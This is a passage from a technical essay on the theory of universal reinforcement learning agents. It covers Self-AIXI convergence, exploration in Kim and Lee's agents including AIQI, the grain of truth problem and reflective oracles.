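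*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that universal agents can fail in this way too, which disproves the 2023 conjecture. For a Solomonoff prior based on a suitably chosen universal machine, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never comes to act optimally by its own prior, even though the prior has a grain of truth. The proof builds on the dogmatic priors that keep AIXI following a bad policy, and, as with those priors, the result depends on the choice of universal machine. Self-AIXI might still converge for other choices, but the condition is not a harmless technicality.

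### Planning further ahead

A partial remedy is to plan more steps before relying on the self-model. An agent that plans two steps ahead would jump, because it would choose whether to swim instead of predicting it. But any fixed number of steps k has a harder case, such as a strait that takes more than k strokes to cross, with a chance to sink at each stroke. The negative result in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* covers every fixed k.

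The same paper proves that convergence no longer needs the off-policy condition if k grows without limit. A k-step planner uses its self-model only for rewards more than k steps away, and those make up at most a fraction γ^k of the total value. With γ = 0.9, this fraction is below 0.01 once k reaches 44.

But a growing horizon requires the computation that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. Even with only two actions and a world that responds predictably, there are about 18 trillion action sequences of length 44. The guarantee is also still relative to the agent's prior. A growing horizon corrects the agent's pessimism about its own later choices but not its pessimism about the world.

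### Adding random exploration

Kim and Lee take a different approach. Their version of Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) with probability 1−τ, and otherwise picks an action at random:

πS(a|h) = (1−τ) [a is the best action] + τ/|A|

Here the bracket is 1 or 0, and |A| is the number of actions. Reinforcement learning researchers call this ε-greedy exploration.

Exploration is an old remedy for AIXI's weaknesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent called BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore, which adds phases of exploration to AIXI and is "weakly asymptotically optimal". This means that the difference between the best possible value and the agent's value, averaged over time, goes to zero in every environment in the class. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the difference itself to go to zero with probability 1. Kim and Lee prove a slightly relaxed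 version of the strong form:

limsup [V∗_μ(h) − V^πS_μ(h)] ≤ ε, with probability 1

The difference may keep returning to its limsup, but it eventually stops exceeding it by any fixed amount. The result holds for every μ in the agent's class of environments, provided the exploring policy is in the agent's class of policies. The ε depends on the exploration rate, and the error terms in the proof add up to 2τ/(1−γ) in the limit. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, this is 0.2.

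This result is stronger than the 2023 theorem in that its values are the true ones in μ. In the lever example where AIXI pulls left forever, the exploring agent pulls right by chance about once in 200 steps when τ = 0.01, so if the world is generous, the agent finds out. Randomness is essential here because no deterministic policy can achieve an ε below 1/4 in every environment of a sufficiently broad class, according to a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that Kim and Lee cite.

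The proof has to show that the agent's Q-values are accurate even for plans that it would not normally carry out. At every step, each action has a probability of at least τ/|A|, so the agent carries out any plan of m actions by accident with a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^m. A mistaken forecast about such a plan is therefore also a mistake about the agent's own future, and merging makes those mistakes go away. If the agent's overall forecast is within β of the truth, its average error about Q-values along the plan is below

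2β (|A|/τ)^m

With two actions and τ = 0.1, the factor (|A|/τ)^m is 8,000 for a plan of three actions. β has to be below about 0.0000006 to bring the error below 0.01. The agent eventually reaches that level, but the theorem doesn't show how soon.

Kim and Lee then bound the agent's total gap by following, for L steps, the actions for which its Q-values fall furthest below the optimal ones. They add up the one-step gaps, discounted by how far in the future they occur. What remains after L steps contributes at most γ^L. Apart from an allowance for the random actions themselves, each one-step gap is small because exploration has made the Q-values accurate along this path too. The 2023 proof needed the off-policy condition to bound the shortfall after the worst action by the shortfall after the agent's own action, whereas the new proof bounds the gaps along the worst path directly.

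With exploration, the agent's true policy on the island jumps at least occasionally, so a jump no longer proves that the agent is reckless. As long as the agent mostly stays, the weight of reckless falls, and the agent would increasingly attribute a jump to its true policy, which nearly always swims. If it does jump, it also sees itself swim.

The remaining assumptions are that the environment and the exploring policy belong to their respective classes and that the agent discounts the future at least geometrically. It is still hard to ensure that the policy belongs to its class. Exploring also has a drawback, because the agent never stops doing it. A patient agent must explore very rarely for the bound to be meaningful. For γ = 0.99, a bound of 0.05 requires τ = 0.00025, or one random choice in 4,000 steps.

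Random actions can also be fatal. Suppose the better island gives a reward of 1 per step, but one of the two actions there takes the agent off a cliff, after which it receives 0 forever. With τ = 0.01, the agent steps off with probability 0.005 at each step. While it is alive, its value with γ = 0.9 is about 0.95, which is within 0.05 of the optimum. But after 1,000 steps, the probability that it is dead is over 99%. The theorem still holds, because no policy can do better after the fall.

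This problem affects asymptotic optimality in general. Leike and Hutter observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can achieve the weak form by walking into a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are very low. Catt and colleagues mention a result that agents satisfying the stronger forms die with certainty, and give this as a reason for using AIXI as their standard instead. An agent can fail by staying on the island forever or by eventually trying everything, and neither theorem identifies the right amount of caution.

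### Predicting reward without a model of the world

Kim and Lee developed this proof for their agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which predicts its future reward directly. AIQI has no environment mixture or policy mixture. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward and explores at rate τ. It is the first agent without an environment model to be proved close to optimal in such general environments.

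AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It does this with a Bayesian mixture over return-predictors, which are rules that give a probability for each level. The mixture learns from past returns, but the return from a given step is known only after H steps. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history only once every N steps, with N at least H, so that each return is complete before the next prediction uses it. It keeps N separate mixtures, one for each position in this cycle.

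AIQI still has a self-reference problem. The return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so AIQI's class of return-predictors must contain the one that is correct for its own policy. If it does, AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal to within ε and comes within ε of the best value in any mixture ξ over the environment class.

AIQI can do badly when it learns from someone else's behavior. Kim and Lee prove this using a task with short rounds. Choosing action 1 throughout a round earns 1, starting with action 1 and then choosing anything else earns 0, and starting with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.3. Suppose the history comes from a policy that, after starting with action 1, keeps choosing it for the rest of the round only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, so it prefers another action, even though it could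 earn 1 by choosing action 1 throughout the round. The same problem occurs in the island example, except that here the low expectations come from another agent's record. AIXI would learn the rules of the task from the same history and plan correctly.

### Experiments with computable approximations

The 2023 experiment on five small tasks did not test the convergence theorem, because both the approximation of AIXI (MC-AIXI) and its self-predicting version (MC-Self-AIXI) still used tree search. Both also explored, taking a random action at step t with probability 0.2 × 0.999^t, or about 200 random actions in a run of 10,000 steps, nearly all in the first half. MC-Self-AIXI was therefore closer to Kim and Lee's exploring agent than to Self-AIXI as defined, though Kim and Lee's proof requires an exploration rate that does not decay.

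Catt and colleagues report that MC-Self-AIXI approached optimal performance on the three tasks where it outperformed MC-AIXI, and that MC-AIXI can also approach it with more computation and data. They consider these results consistent with a theory in which both agents converge to optimal behavior and self-prediction can speed up convergence. But their theorems prove convergence to AIXI under the off-policy condition, and they don't show that either agent learns faster.

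Kim and Lee tested an approximation of AIQI against MC-AIXI on three of the same tasks: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid. Both used context tree weighting, the averaging method from the 2023 experiment. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds and plotted the average reward against running time. AIQI did better than MC-AIXI on all three tasks for the same computing time. It chooses actions much faster because it makes one prediction per action and does no search.

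This is good evidence that AIQI takes little compute to run, but the baseline was weak. To save time, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI after 10,000 steps, while AIQI ran for 100,000. They also cut MC-AIXI's search on the grid to 40 simulations per step, compared with 500 in the 2023 experiment. MC-AIXI's exploration settings came from earlier, longer runs. With the listed decay rates, it would still have been choosing at random on about 60% of steps in two tasks, and 95% in rock-paper-scissors, when its 5,000-step learning period ended. Kim and Lee didn't compare AIQI with MC-Self-AIXI, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting rewards directly works better than predicting one's own actions.

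AIQI's settings were also far from those the theorem requires, as the table shows for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Setting | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of reward predicted (H) | 66 | 2 to 12 |
| Levels of reward (M) | at least 1,000 | 9 to 13 |
| Steps between inserted returns (N) | at least 104 | same as H |
| Lowest exploration rate (τ) | at most 0.001 | 0.01 |

The theorem's settings are sufficient but may not be necessary, and small games with quick rewards need much less foresight. AIQI's success on these games therefore doesn't depend on the guarantee. The games also restart after each round, like the 2023 tasks, so an agent can recover from a bad choice and loses little reward by exploring at random.

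## Why a policy class may fail to contain the agent's own policy

The convergence proof assumes that πS, the policy Self-AIXI follows, is in the agent's class P of candidate policies. If it is, ζ dominates πS and learns to predict the agent's actions. Without dominance, ζ may not learn to predict them, and every theorem in the 2023 paper that compares Self-AIXI's value with AIXI's can fail. The paper's theorem about classes of environments where one policy can learn to act optimally depends on a different assumption. Catt and colleagues left the search for suitable policy classes to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues count the lack of such a class among the gaps in the proof.

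### Containing the mixture and containing the agent

The mixture policy ζ predicts the agent's actions, while πS is the policy the agent follows by comparing Q-values computed from ζ. The convergence proof requires πS to be in the policy class P, but not ζ. Catt and colleagues describe the condition πS ∈ P as "meaning that the mixture policy is itself part of the policy class", but the condition is about πS, not ζ.

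A policy class can contain either the agent's own policy, πS, or the mixture over the class, ζ, without containing the other. The class in the island example contains πS but not ζ, which at first gives jumping a probability of 0.005 and so matches neither the "cautious" candidate (0) nor the "reckless" one (0.5). A class whose only member chooses between two levers by tossing a coin contains its own mixture, but it doesn't contain the policy of an agent that knows the left lever pays more, because that agent will always pull left.

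### Enlarging the class

Anyone who wants the environment mixture ξ in its own class can simply add it. Give ξ the weight w₀ and multiply the other weights by 1−w₀, and the new mixture is

(1−w₀)ξ + w₀ξ = ξ

so nothing has changed. The same trick works for ζ. Catt and colleagues suggest applying this logic to policies too, and add that πS must be in the class. But adding πS gives

ζ′ = (1−w₀)ζ + w₀πS

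which is a different self-model unless ζ already equals πS. It leads to different Q-values and possibly to a different policy, in which case the class contains the old agent's policy and not the new one's.

Adding an agent's own policy to its class can change that policy, so that the class still doesn't contain it. This can happen to Kim and Lee's exploring agent in the L/R game, where L gives an immediate reward of 0.2, and R followed by R gives a reward of 1. Suppose τ = 0.1, so the agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.95, and its class contains only a policy that plays R with probability 0.1 at each step. The expected reward from playing R first is then 0.1, so the agent prefers L at the first step and R at the second. Its own policy therefore plays R with probability 0.05 at the first step and 0.95 at the second. Suppose this policy is added to the class with weight one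 half. If the agent played R first, the weight of the added policy would fall to 1/3, because it gives that move probability 0.05 and the original policy gives it 0.1. The agent would then expect to play R again with probability 0.38. The expected reward from playing R first is now 0.38, which is more than 0.2, so the agent prefers R at the first step, and its new policy is not in the class.

In this small game, adding the new policy as well is enough, but in general the process is not guaranteed to stop. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this process for two players who predict each other. Adding one player's policy to the other's class changes the other's best response, which then has to be added too. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the agents defined over it.

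Self-AIXI without exploration is a special case because adding its policy πS to the class does not change that policy, if the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule. After any action that πS would not take, the weight of πS drops to zero, so the values of those actions do not change. The value of the action that πS takes cannot fall, because the enlarged class's mixture ζ′ gives some weight to continuing with πS, which is at least as good as continuing with the original mixture ζ. The best action therefore stays best, and the enlarged class contains the agent's policy.

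The designer can formally satisfy the assumption by defining an agent and then adding its policy to the class by hand. But to use the added hypothesis, the new agent must work out what the original agent would do at every simulated future step, which brings back much of the computation that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. This method also doesn't cover exploring agents or environments that contain other learners, and the off-policy condition can still fail.

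### The diagonal argument

Starting with a class large enough to guarantee that it contains πS would be more natural, but a diagonal argument limits how large the class can be.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Let δ be the policy that always plays the action to which ζ gives the lower probability, and plays 0 if they are equal. At every step, ζ gives δ's action a probability of at most 1/2. After t steps, ζ gives δ's sequence of actions a probability of at most 2^−t, while δ itself gives it probability 1. If ζ dominated δ with some constant c > 0, then 2^−t would have to be at least c for every t. But 2^−t eventually falls below any positive c; for c equal to one in a million, this takes 20 steps. Since a mixture dominates all its members, δ is not in the class. ζ also never learns to predict δ, because the probability it gives δ's next action never rises above 1/2.

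Every mixture ζ has such a δ. This limits the choice of class when a program can calculate ζ's predictions to any requested precision, because a program can then also carry out a slightly modified δ. A program can't always detect an exact tie, so it calculates ζ(0|h) to within 0.01 and plays 0 if the result is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. ζ gives each chosen action probability at most 0.51, so it gives the first t actions probability at most 0.51^t, which also goes to zero. Therefore no policy mixture with computable predictions dominates every computable policy, and a self-model whose class contains all computable policies can't be computable.

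By itself this doesn't show that πS is missing from the class. Self-AIXI seeks reward, and ζ may predict it perfectly well while failing on δ. However, some environments reward unpredictability. Let μ be an environment that pays 1 whenever the agent plays δ's action and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the environment class contains μ with weight w, and that ζ dominates πS. Then:

- The agent can play δ's action only finitely often, because each time it does, the probability that ζ gives to its actions so far is roughly halved, and dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.
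- From some point on, its reward is therefore always 0. Its forecasts merge with the truth, so V^πS_ξ(h), its expected reward if it carries on as πS, falls towards 0. The Q-value of the action it takes is never higher than this.
- As in the proof that no program computes AIXI, the weight of μ never falls below w. Playing δ's action is therefore always worth at least (1−γ)w, and the agent must eventually play it again.

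This is a contradiction, so ζ does not dominate πS. If ζ is computable and the agent considers all computable environments, then μ is one of those environments, and πS lies outside any such policy class. If ζ is not computable, μ may not be in the environment class, and the argument does not settle whether the policy class contains πS. This is why the argument does not apply to the class with πS added by hand, where πS and ζ′ are both uncomputable.

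### The computability gap

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. In the case of AIXI, the mixture ξ and the environments in the class are all lower semicomputable, so the class can contain ξ. The diagonal argument doesn't forbid this, because ξ's predictions are not computable. Each prediction is the probability of a longer history divided by the probability of a shorter one. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but the ratio of its estimates may rise and fall, and the program can't compute how close that ratio is to the true value. AIXI chooses actions by comparing values built from these predictions, which makes its policy harder to compute than ξ or any environment in its class.

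Self-AIXI has the same gap. Leike and Hutter's proof that no program computes AIXI also applies to πS. So if the agent considers all computable environments, the class of all computable policies does not contain πS. Adding policies that are harder to compute also makes ζ harder to compute, and the larger class may still not contain πS.

A reader's comment on the essay *Embedded World-Models* (2018) makes the general point that the strategies an agent could practically carry out usually don't include searching through all of those strategies and following the best one.

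### The grain of truth problem in games

Game theorists met this problem first, because players in a game have to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best response to a prior over the others' strategies. They proved that if every prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

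It is easy to find small policy classes that contain the agent's best response. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Leike and colleagues describe a class with one policy for each time t, which cooperates until time t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The class also includes a policy that never defects first. Whatever the prior over this class, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. But adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to make the best response a policy outside the class.

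The economist John Nachbar showed that this is common. In many repeated games, according to Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves a more general version. Two players discount the future and see each other's past actions, and each has a set of strategies that the other considers possible. No beliefs can meet all of these conditions:

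- Learnability: if both players use strategies from these sets, each player's next-step forecasts become accurate, except on a vanishing fraction of steps.
- Diversity: the sets contain simple variants of their members. If a strategy is in one set, so are the strategies obtained by relabelling its actions, and the other set contains a counterpart. For every strategy that randomises, there is also a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
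- Consistency: each player's own set contains a strategy that is as close to optimal as one likes, given that player's beliefs.

The theorem also needs a premise about the game. The most that a player can guarantee with one fixed action must be less than what the player can get by responding optimally to the opponent's most damaging randomisation. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they don't, these numbers are 0 and 1/2. (For players who are impatient enough, it suffices that neither has an action that is always at least as good as the others.)

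The proof gives each deterministic strategy an "evil twin", an opponent that always chooses whatever is worst for that strategy. The diversity condition ensures that the player considers the twin possible. If the player can learn to predict the twin, it will see that its own strategy is a mistake, so that strategy was not optimal given its beliefs. The third part of the condition extends this argument to strategies that randomise. The twin defeats a strategy much as δ defeats a self-model. Nachbar notes that diversity holds for sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as strategies with bounded memory or those that a Turing machine can carry out.

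Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restriction on the players' beliefs or learning rules. They start from a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires randomising over all the actions. Before play begins, they add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff and tell each player only its own payoffs. A perfectly rational player randomises only if two actions are exactly equally good, which now has probability zero for players who look only one step ahead. Each of these players therefore plays a definite action, and if both predicted the other's action correctly, the loser would switch. They extend the result to players who look further ahead, and prove that with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other.

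These theorems don't apply directly to Self-AIXI, which predicts itself rather than an opponent with conflicting interests, though an environment like μ makes it play matching pennies against its own self-model. Self-AIXI also doesn't need to be able to predict every policy in a diverse class. Similarly, Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that convergence requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, which is possible in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games. The theorems give more reason to doubt that a natural, diverse class contains its own best responses. Leike and colleagues found a large class that does contain them by giving policies access to a reflective oracle, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves the corresponding result for environments that contain other Bayesian agents.

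### When the class contains only a similar policy

Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to perform well even if its policy class does not contain its exact policy, as long as some policy in the class is close to the optimal one. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

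An agent can act suboptimally even when its policy class contains an optimal policy. The island example shows this if we add a "bold" policy, which is optimal because it jumps at once and then swims, and give it a weight of 0.001 taken from cautious. After a jump, bold would have a weight of 1/6 and reckless 5/6, so the agent would expect to swim with probability 0.25. Jumping is therefore worth 0.225, less than the 0.5 for staying, and the agent stays. Bold would have jumped, so its weight drops to zero and the agent stays forever.

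What helps is a policy close to the agent's own. Let π̂ be a policy in the class with weight ω. Since ζ is at least ωπ̂,

−ln ζ(a||e) ≤ ln(1/ω) − ln π̂(a||e)

so over any stretch of time, ζ's total loss in predicting the agent exceeds π̂'s by at most ln(1/ω). Suppose π̂ gives the agent's action at step t the probability 1 − 1/(t+1)². The product of these probabilities never falls below 1/2, so ζ dominates πS with the constant ω/2, and the convergence proof works as if πS were in the class.

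If π̂ instead gives the agent's action probability 0.99 at every step, its errors persist. In the long run, ζ gives other actions an average probability of at most about 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the value of following ζ can then differ from that of following πS by 0.1 on average. If the off-policy condition holds with α = 0.05, the bound on the average gap to AIXI is 0.1/0.055, or about 1.8, which is uninformative. If π̂ gives the agent's action probability 0.9999, the bound is about 0.018.

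A policy can agree with the agent on almost every step and still have a large loss. If a deterministic policy matches the agent for 999 steps and differs on the next, it gives the agent's action probability zero on that step, and Bayes' rule sets the policy's weight to zero permanently. A policy close to the agent's own is therefore useful only if it gives some probability to actions other than the one it considers most likely.

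Exact membership is also unnecessary if the class contains policies whose average loss is arbitrarily small, because ζ's average loss then goes to zero. Nachbar discusses a related case, where a player faces a coin of unknown bias. A continuous prior gives the exact bias probability zero but every range around it positive probability, and the forecasts still become accurate. The class contains no such approximation to δ, because ζ loses at least ln 2 (about 0.69) on each of δ's actions, so by the same inequality every policy in the class loses at least that much per step in the long run.

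## How reflective oracles let an agent's class contain the agent

The policy δ in the diagonal argument defeats a self-model because a program can compute which action the self-model assigns a lower probability and then take it. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem by giving programs access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. In borderline cases, the oracle can answer at random. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a class of policies that contains both its own mixture and a version of Self-AIXI.

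### What the oracle answers

Let T(1|x) be the probability that a program T, which can toss coins, outputs 1 when given the input x. A program with access to an oracle O can also pause, put a question to O and continue in a way that depends on the answer. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p:

Does T, given x and access to this same oracle, output 1 with probability greater than p?

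The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q between T(1|x) and 1 − T(0|x) such that O always answers yes when p < q and always answers no when p > q. When p = q, it may answer yes with any probability.

If T always outputs 0 or 1, q is T's probability of outputting 1. But some programs run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. Then q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle treats T as if it output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1−q. Wyeth and colleagues call this completing the program's distribution. It turns every program into a forecast whose probabilities add up to 1.

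A program can estimate q to any precision by querying the oracle on whether q is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow q to an interval of length 1/1024. If a threshold equals q, either answer is harmless, because q is then an endpoint of the remaining interval. But a program cannot in general determine whether q is exactly 1/2 or only very close to it, which the diagonal argument requires.

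### The contradiction settles at one half

A program can ask O whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If O always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if O always answered no, it would always output 1, so O would be wrong either way. If O answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.3, and O would then have to answer no every time. The only consistent solution is for O to answer yes with probability 1/2, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold at which O can randomize.

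Something similar happens to δ. A program with access to O can run a close relative, δ′, which asks O whether ζ gives action 1 a probability above 1/2, and plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose ζ dominates δ′. Whenever ζ's probability for action 1 is not exactly 1/2, δ′ is certain to play the action that ζ considered less likely, so ζ's probability for the whole sequence, divided by δ′'s, falls by more than half. Dominance keeps this ratio above a fixed positive number, so with probability 1 such steps happen only finitely often. From then on ζ gives each action probability exactly 1/2, and δ′'s own probabilities approach 1/2, so the self-model learns to predict the policy that was meant to defeat it.

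### Why such oracles exist

The oracle's answers and the programs' behavior depend on each other, so it isn't obvious that any oracle fits the definition. The self-contradicting program shows how the proof works. Let o be the probability that O answers yes about it. If o is below 1/2, the correct answer is yes, so o should be 1. If o is above 1/2, o should be 0. A graph of the correct o against the actual o therefore stays at 1 until the midpoint and then drops to 0, jumping over the diagonal where the two are equal. The definition allows any answer at the threshold, which fills the gap with a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

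The full proof does this for all programs and questions at once. Wyeth and colleagues consider tables that list the probability that each program, paused at any point in its run, goes on to produce each output, and the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. Each table has a set of permitted successors, in which each output probability is the average of the old table's output probabilities one computing step later, and each answer agrees with the old table's output probabilities, with any value allowed when the relevant probability equals the question's threshold. A table that is its own permitted successor describes a reflective oracle. A fixed-point theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1952, extending one by Shizuo Kakutani, guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires the permitted successors of a table to form a non-empty convex set, so that any blend of two permitted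 successors is also permitted. It also requires that if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their permitted successors both converge, the limit of the successors is a permitted successor of the limit of the tables. This would fail without the freedom at thresholds.

This proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues supplied a search that works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it takes the first k questions, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^−k, runs each program involved for k steps, and rejects any set of answers that these runs contradict. It then extends a surviving set to stage k+1, adjusting the old answers slightly, and backtracks if no extension survives. Because a reflective oracle exists, some path through the stages never fails. Each stage has only finitely many sets of answers, so the search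 eventually settles on one at each stage, and these choices converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable.

Leike and colleagues also prove that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Suppose some program could decide halting using whichever reflective oracle it was given. It could then do so using a limit-computable reflective oracle, O, and deciding halting is enough to calculate O's answers. Another program could therefore calculate O's answer about itself, instead of querying O, and do the opposite. Since that program's output would be certain, O could not answer at random, and its answer would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective.

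### Building the agent

Wyeth and colleagues call a policy reflective-oracle computable if some program with access to O chooses actions with that policy's probabilities. The class of these policies includes every computable policy. The computable policies alone cannot be listed, because no test identifies the programs that always produce an action. O removes this obstacle by completing every program to a proper policy, so listing the programs with access to O lists the whole class.

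The next step is a mixture ζ that belongs to this class and dominates it, which is Theorem 20 of the paper. The obvious candidate is the weighted sum of all the policies. But simplicity weights, such as those AIXI uses, add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below, so the sum's predictions are hard to compute for the same reason as ξ's. The solution is a program Z that gives action aₜ, after history h, the probability

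Σ ω(π) × [π(a₁…aₜ₋₁ || e₁…eₜ₋₁) / ζ(a₁…aₜ₋₁ || e₁…eₜ₋₁)] × π(aₜ|h)

where the sum runs over the class and ζ is the policy that O produces by completing Z. The definition refers to itself, but Z never has to run itself. It contains its own source code, asks O about that code, and finds the denominator by repeated halving. Completion can only add probability, so ζ(aₜ|h) is at least this sum. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

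ζ(a₁…aₜ || e₁…eₜ₋₁) ≥ Σ ω(π) π(a₁…aₜ || e₁…eₜ₋₁)

so ζ dominates every policy in the class with its weight as the constant. And since ζ comes from a program with access to O, it is in the class too. If the weights add up to 1, ζ is exactly the Bayesian mixture.

Self-AIXI also needs an environment mixture ξ. Theorem 30 allows any dominant ξ whose predictions an ordinary program can calculate to any requested precision. The theorem doesn't cover the class of all environments with such predictions, because no program can list them. Theorem 31 avoids this problem by letting environments consult the same oracle as policies. The oracle must then be "typed", meaning it completes an agent's program with actions and an environment's program with percepts. The resulting class contains every computable environment and also environments in which other agents use the oracle.

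Finally, the agent has to choose. With the oracle, a program can calculate Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) to any precision, because discounting limits how much the distant future can matter. To compare actions a and b, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ [1 + Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) − Q^ζ_ξ(h,b)]

This is above 1/2 exactly when a is better. The agent asks O whether it is above 1/2, and takes a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best so far. This procedure is a program with access to O, so its policy πS belongs to the class.

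The same comparison works with the optimal Q-values in place of Q^ζ_ξ. Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that considers all oracle-computable environments, is therefore also oracle-computable. Unlike the original AIXI, it can consider environments that contain another agent like itself. The oracle thus places full planners, as well as agents that predict themselves, inside their own classes.

### Why the oracle has to break ties

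If two actions are exactly equally good, a program that compares better and better estimates of their values never finishes. A fixed rule such as "pull left if the values are equal" doesn't help, because the program has no way to test for equality. How the agent breaks ties matters even though it loses nothing by choosing either action, because it affects what others should predict about the agent, and those predictions can affect the rewards.

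In a one-step game, an agent pulls one of two levers. Before it does, a machine asks the oracle whether the agent will pull left with probability above 0.8. If the answer is yes, only the right lever gives a reward of 1, and if it is no, only the left lever does. The agent knows these rules. If its probability of pulling left were above 0.8, only the right lever would give a reward, so it would pull right. If the probability were below 0.8, only the left lever would give a reward, so it would be certain to pull left. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.8. The agent will randomize only if the levers are equally good, so the oracle must answer yes to the machine's question half the time. The agent's own question, whether left is better than right, is then also at its threshold, and the oracle answers yes to it with probability 0.8.

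An agent that always broke ties by going left, or by flipping a fair coin, could not exist consistently in this game. The tie-breaking probability that works depends on the machine's threshold, so a designer can't fix it in advance, but a reflective oracle supplies it. Theorems 30 and 31 therefore show that the class contains some stochastic policy that maximises Q^ζ_ξ, not that it contains every such policy.

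### What membership does not settle

Because πS is in the policy class, ζ learns to predict the agent's actions. The proof of convergence to AIXI also needs an off-policy condition, which membership in the class doesn't guarantee and which Wyeth and colleagues leave aside. Reflective oracles don't guarantee it either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Self-AIXI can fail to converge under some Solomonoff priors, and the theorem covers programs with access to any oracle, including a reflective one.

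The construction does help with Kim and Lee's remedy, random exploration, which requires the policy class to contain the exploring policy. The exploring version of πS is oracle-computable too, because a program can toss a biased coin to decide whether to pick an action at random or use the oracle to find the best one.

### Players who predict each other

Leike and colleagues developed this approach for games. For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment. If the game is computable and the other players' policies are oracle-computable, that environment is in the player's class.

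Wyeth and colleagues first treat repeated games with known rules. Each player uses ζ to predict every opponent and chooses the best response. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response.

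Bayesian players who don't know the rules may explore too little to find good responses. The paper's positive result for this case uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this in a computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response goes to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

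Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the class violates the theorem's requirement that every randomising strategy have a deterministic counterpart. For example, a policy can ask the oracle at step t what the t-th program on the list will do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and the one in position n never takes the same action as this policy at step n. So no deterministic policy in the class can imitate it.

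Foster and Young's result depends on random changes to the payoffs that rule out exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, because it has some freedom in how it completes programs that don't halt, and these programs are part of each player's beliefs.

### The Reflective Universal Inductor

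A drawback of that freedom is that a reflective oracle assigns predictions even to a program that runs forever and so provides no information about the world. These predictions enter the mixture with the program's full prior weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a different oracle that leaves out the probability assigned this way.

The programs in this framework print whole histories, both actions and percepts, one bit at a time. Let ρ be the weighted sum of the distributions they produce. Given a bit b, a history h and a threshold p, the new oracle answers yes if ρ(b|h) is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and may randomise if the two are equal. A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, but this one answers questions only about the predictor ρ, which the paper calls the Reflective Universal Inductor. The new oracle is still reflective because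 the programs that make up ρ can consult it about ρ.

Proving that it exists again means finding a fixed point. A choice of answers determines how the programs behave, their behavior determines ρ, and ρ determines which answers are correct. The paper proves that for every lower semicomputable prior that gives all the programs positive weight, some choice of answers reproduces itself. The proof requires a program to fix a maximum number of questions for each bit before it prints that bit, without consulting the oracle, and then stay within that limit. Reflective oracles don't need this restriction. It is not known whether a given prior allows only one inductor.

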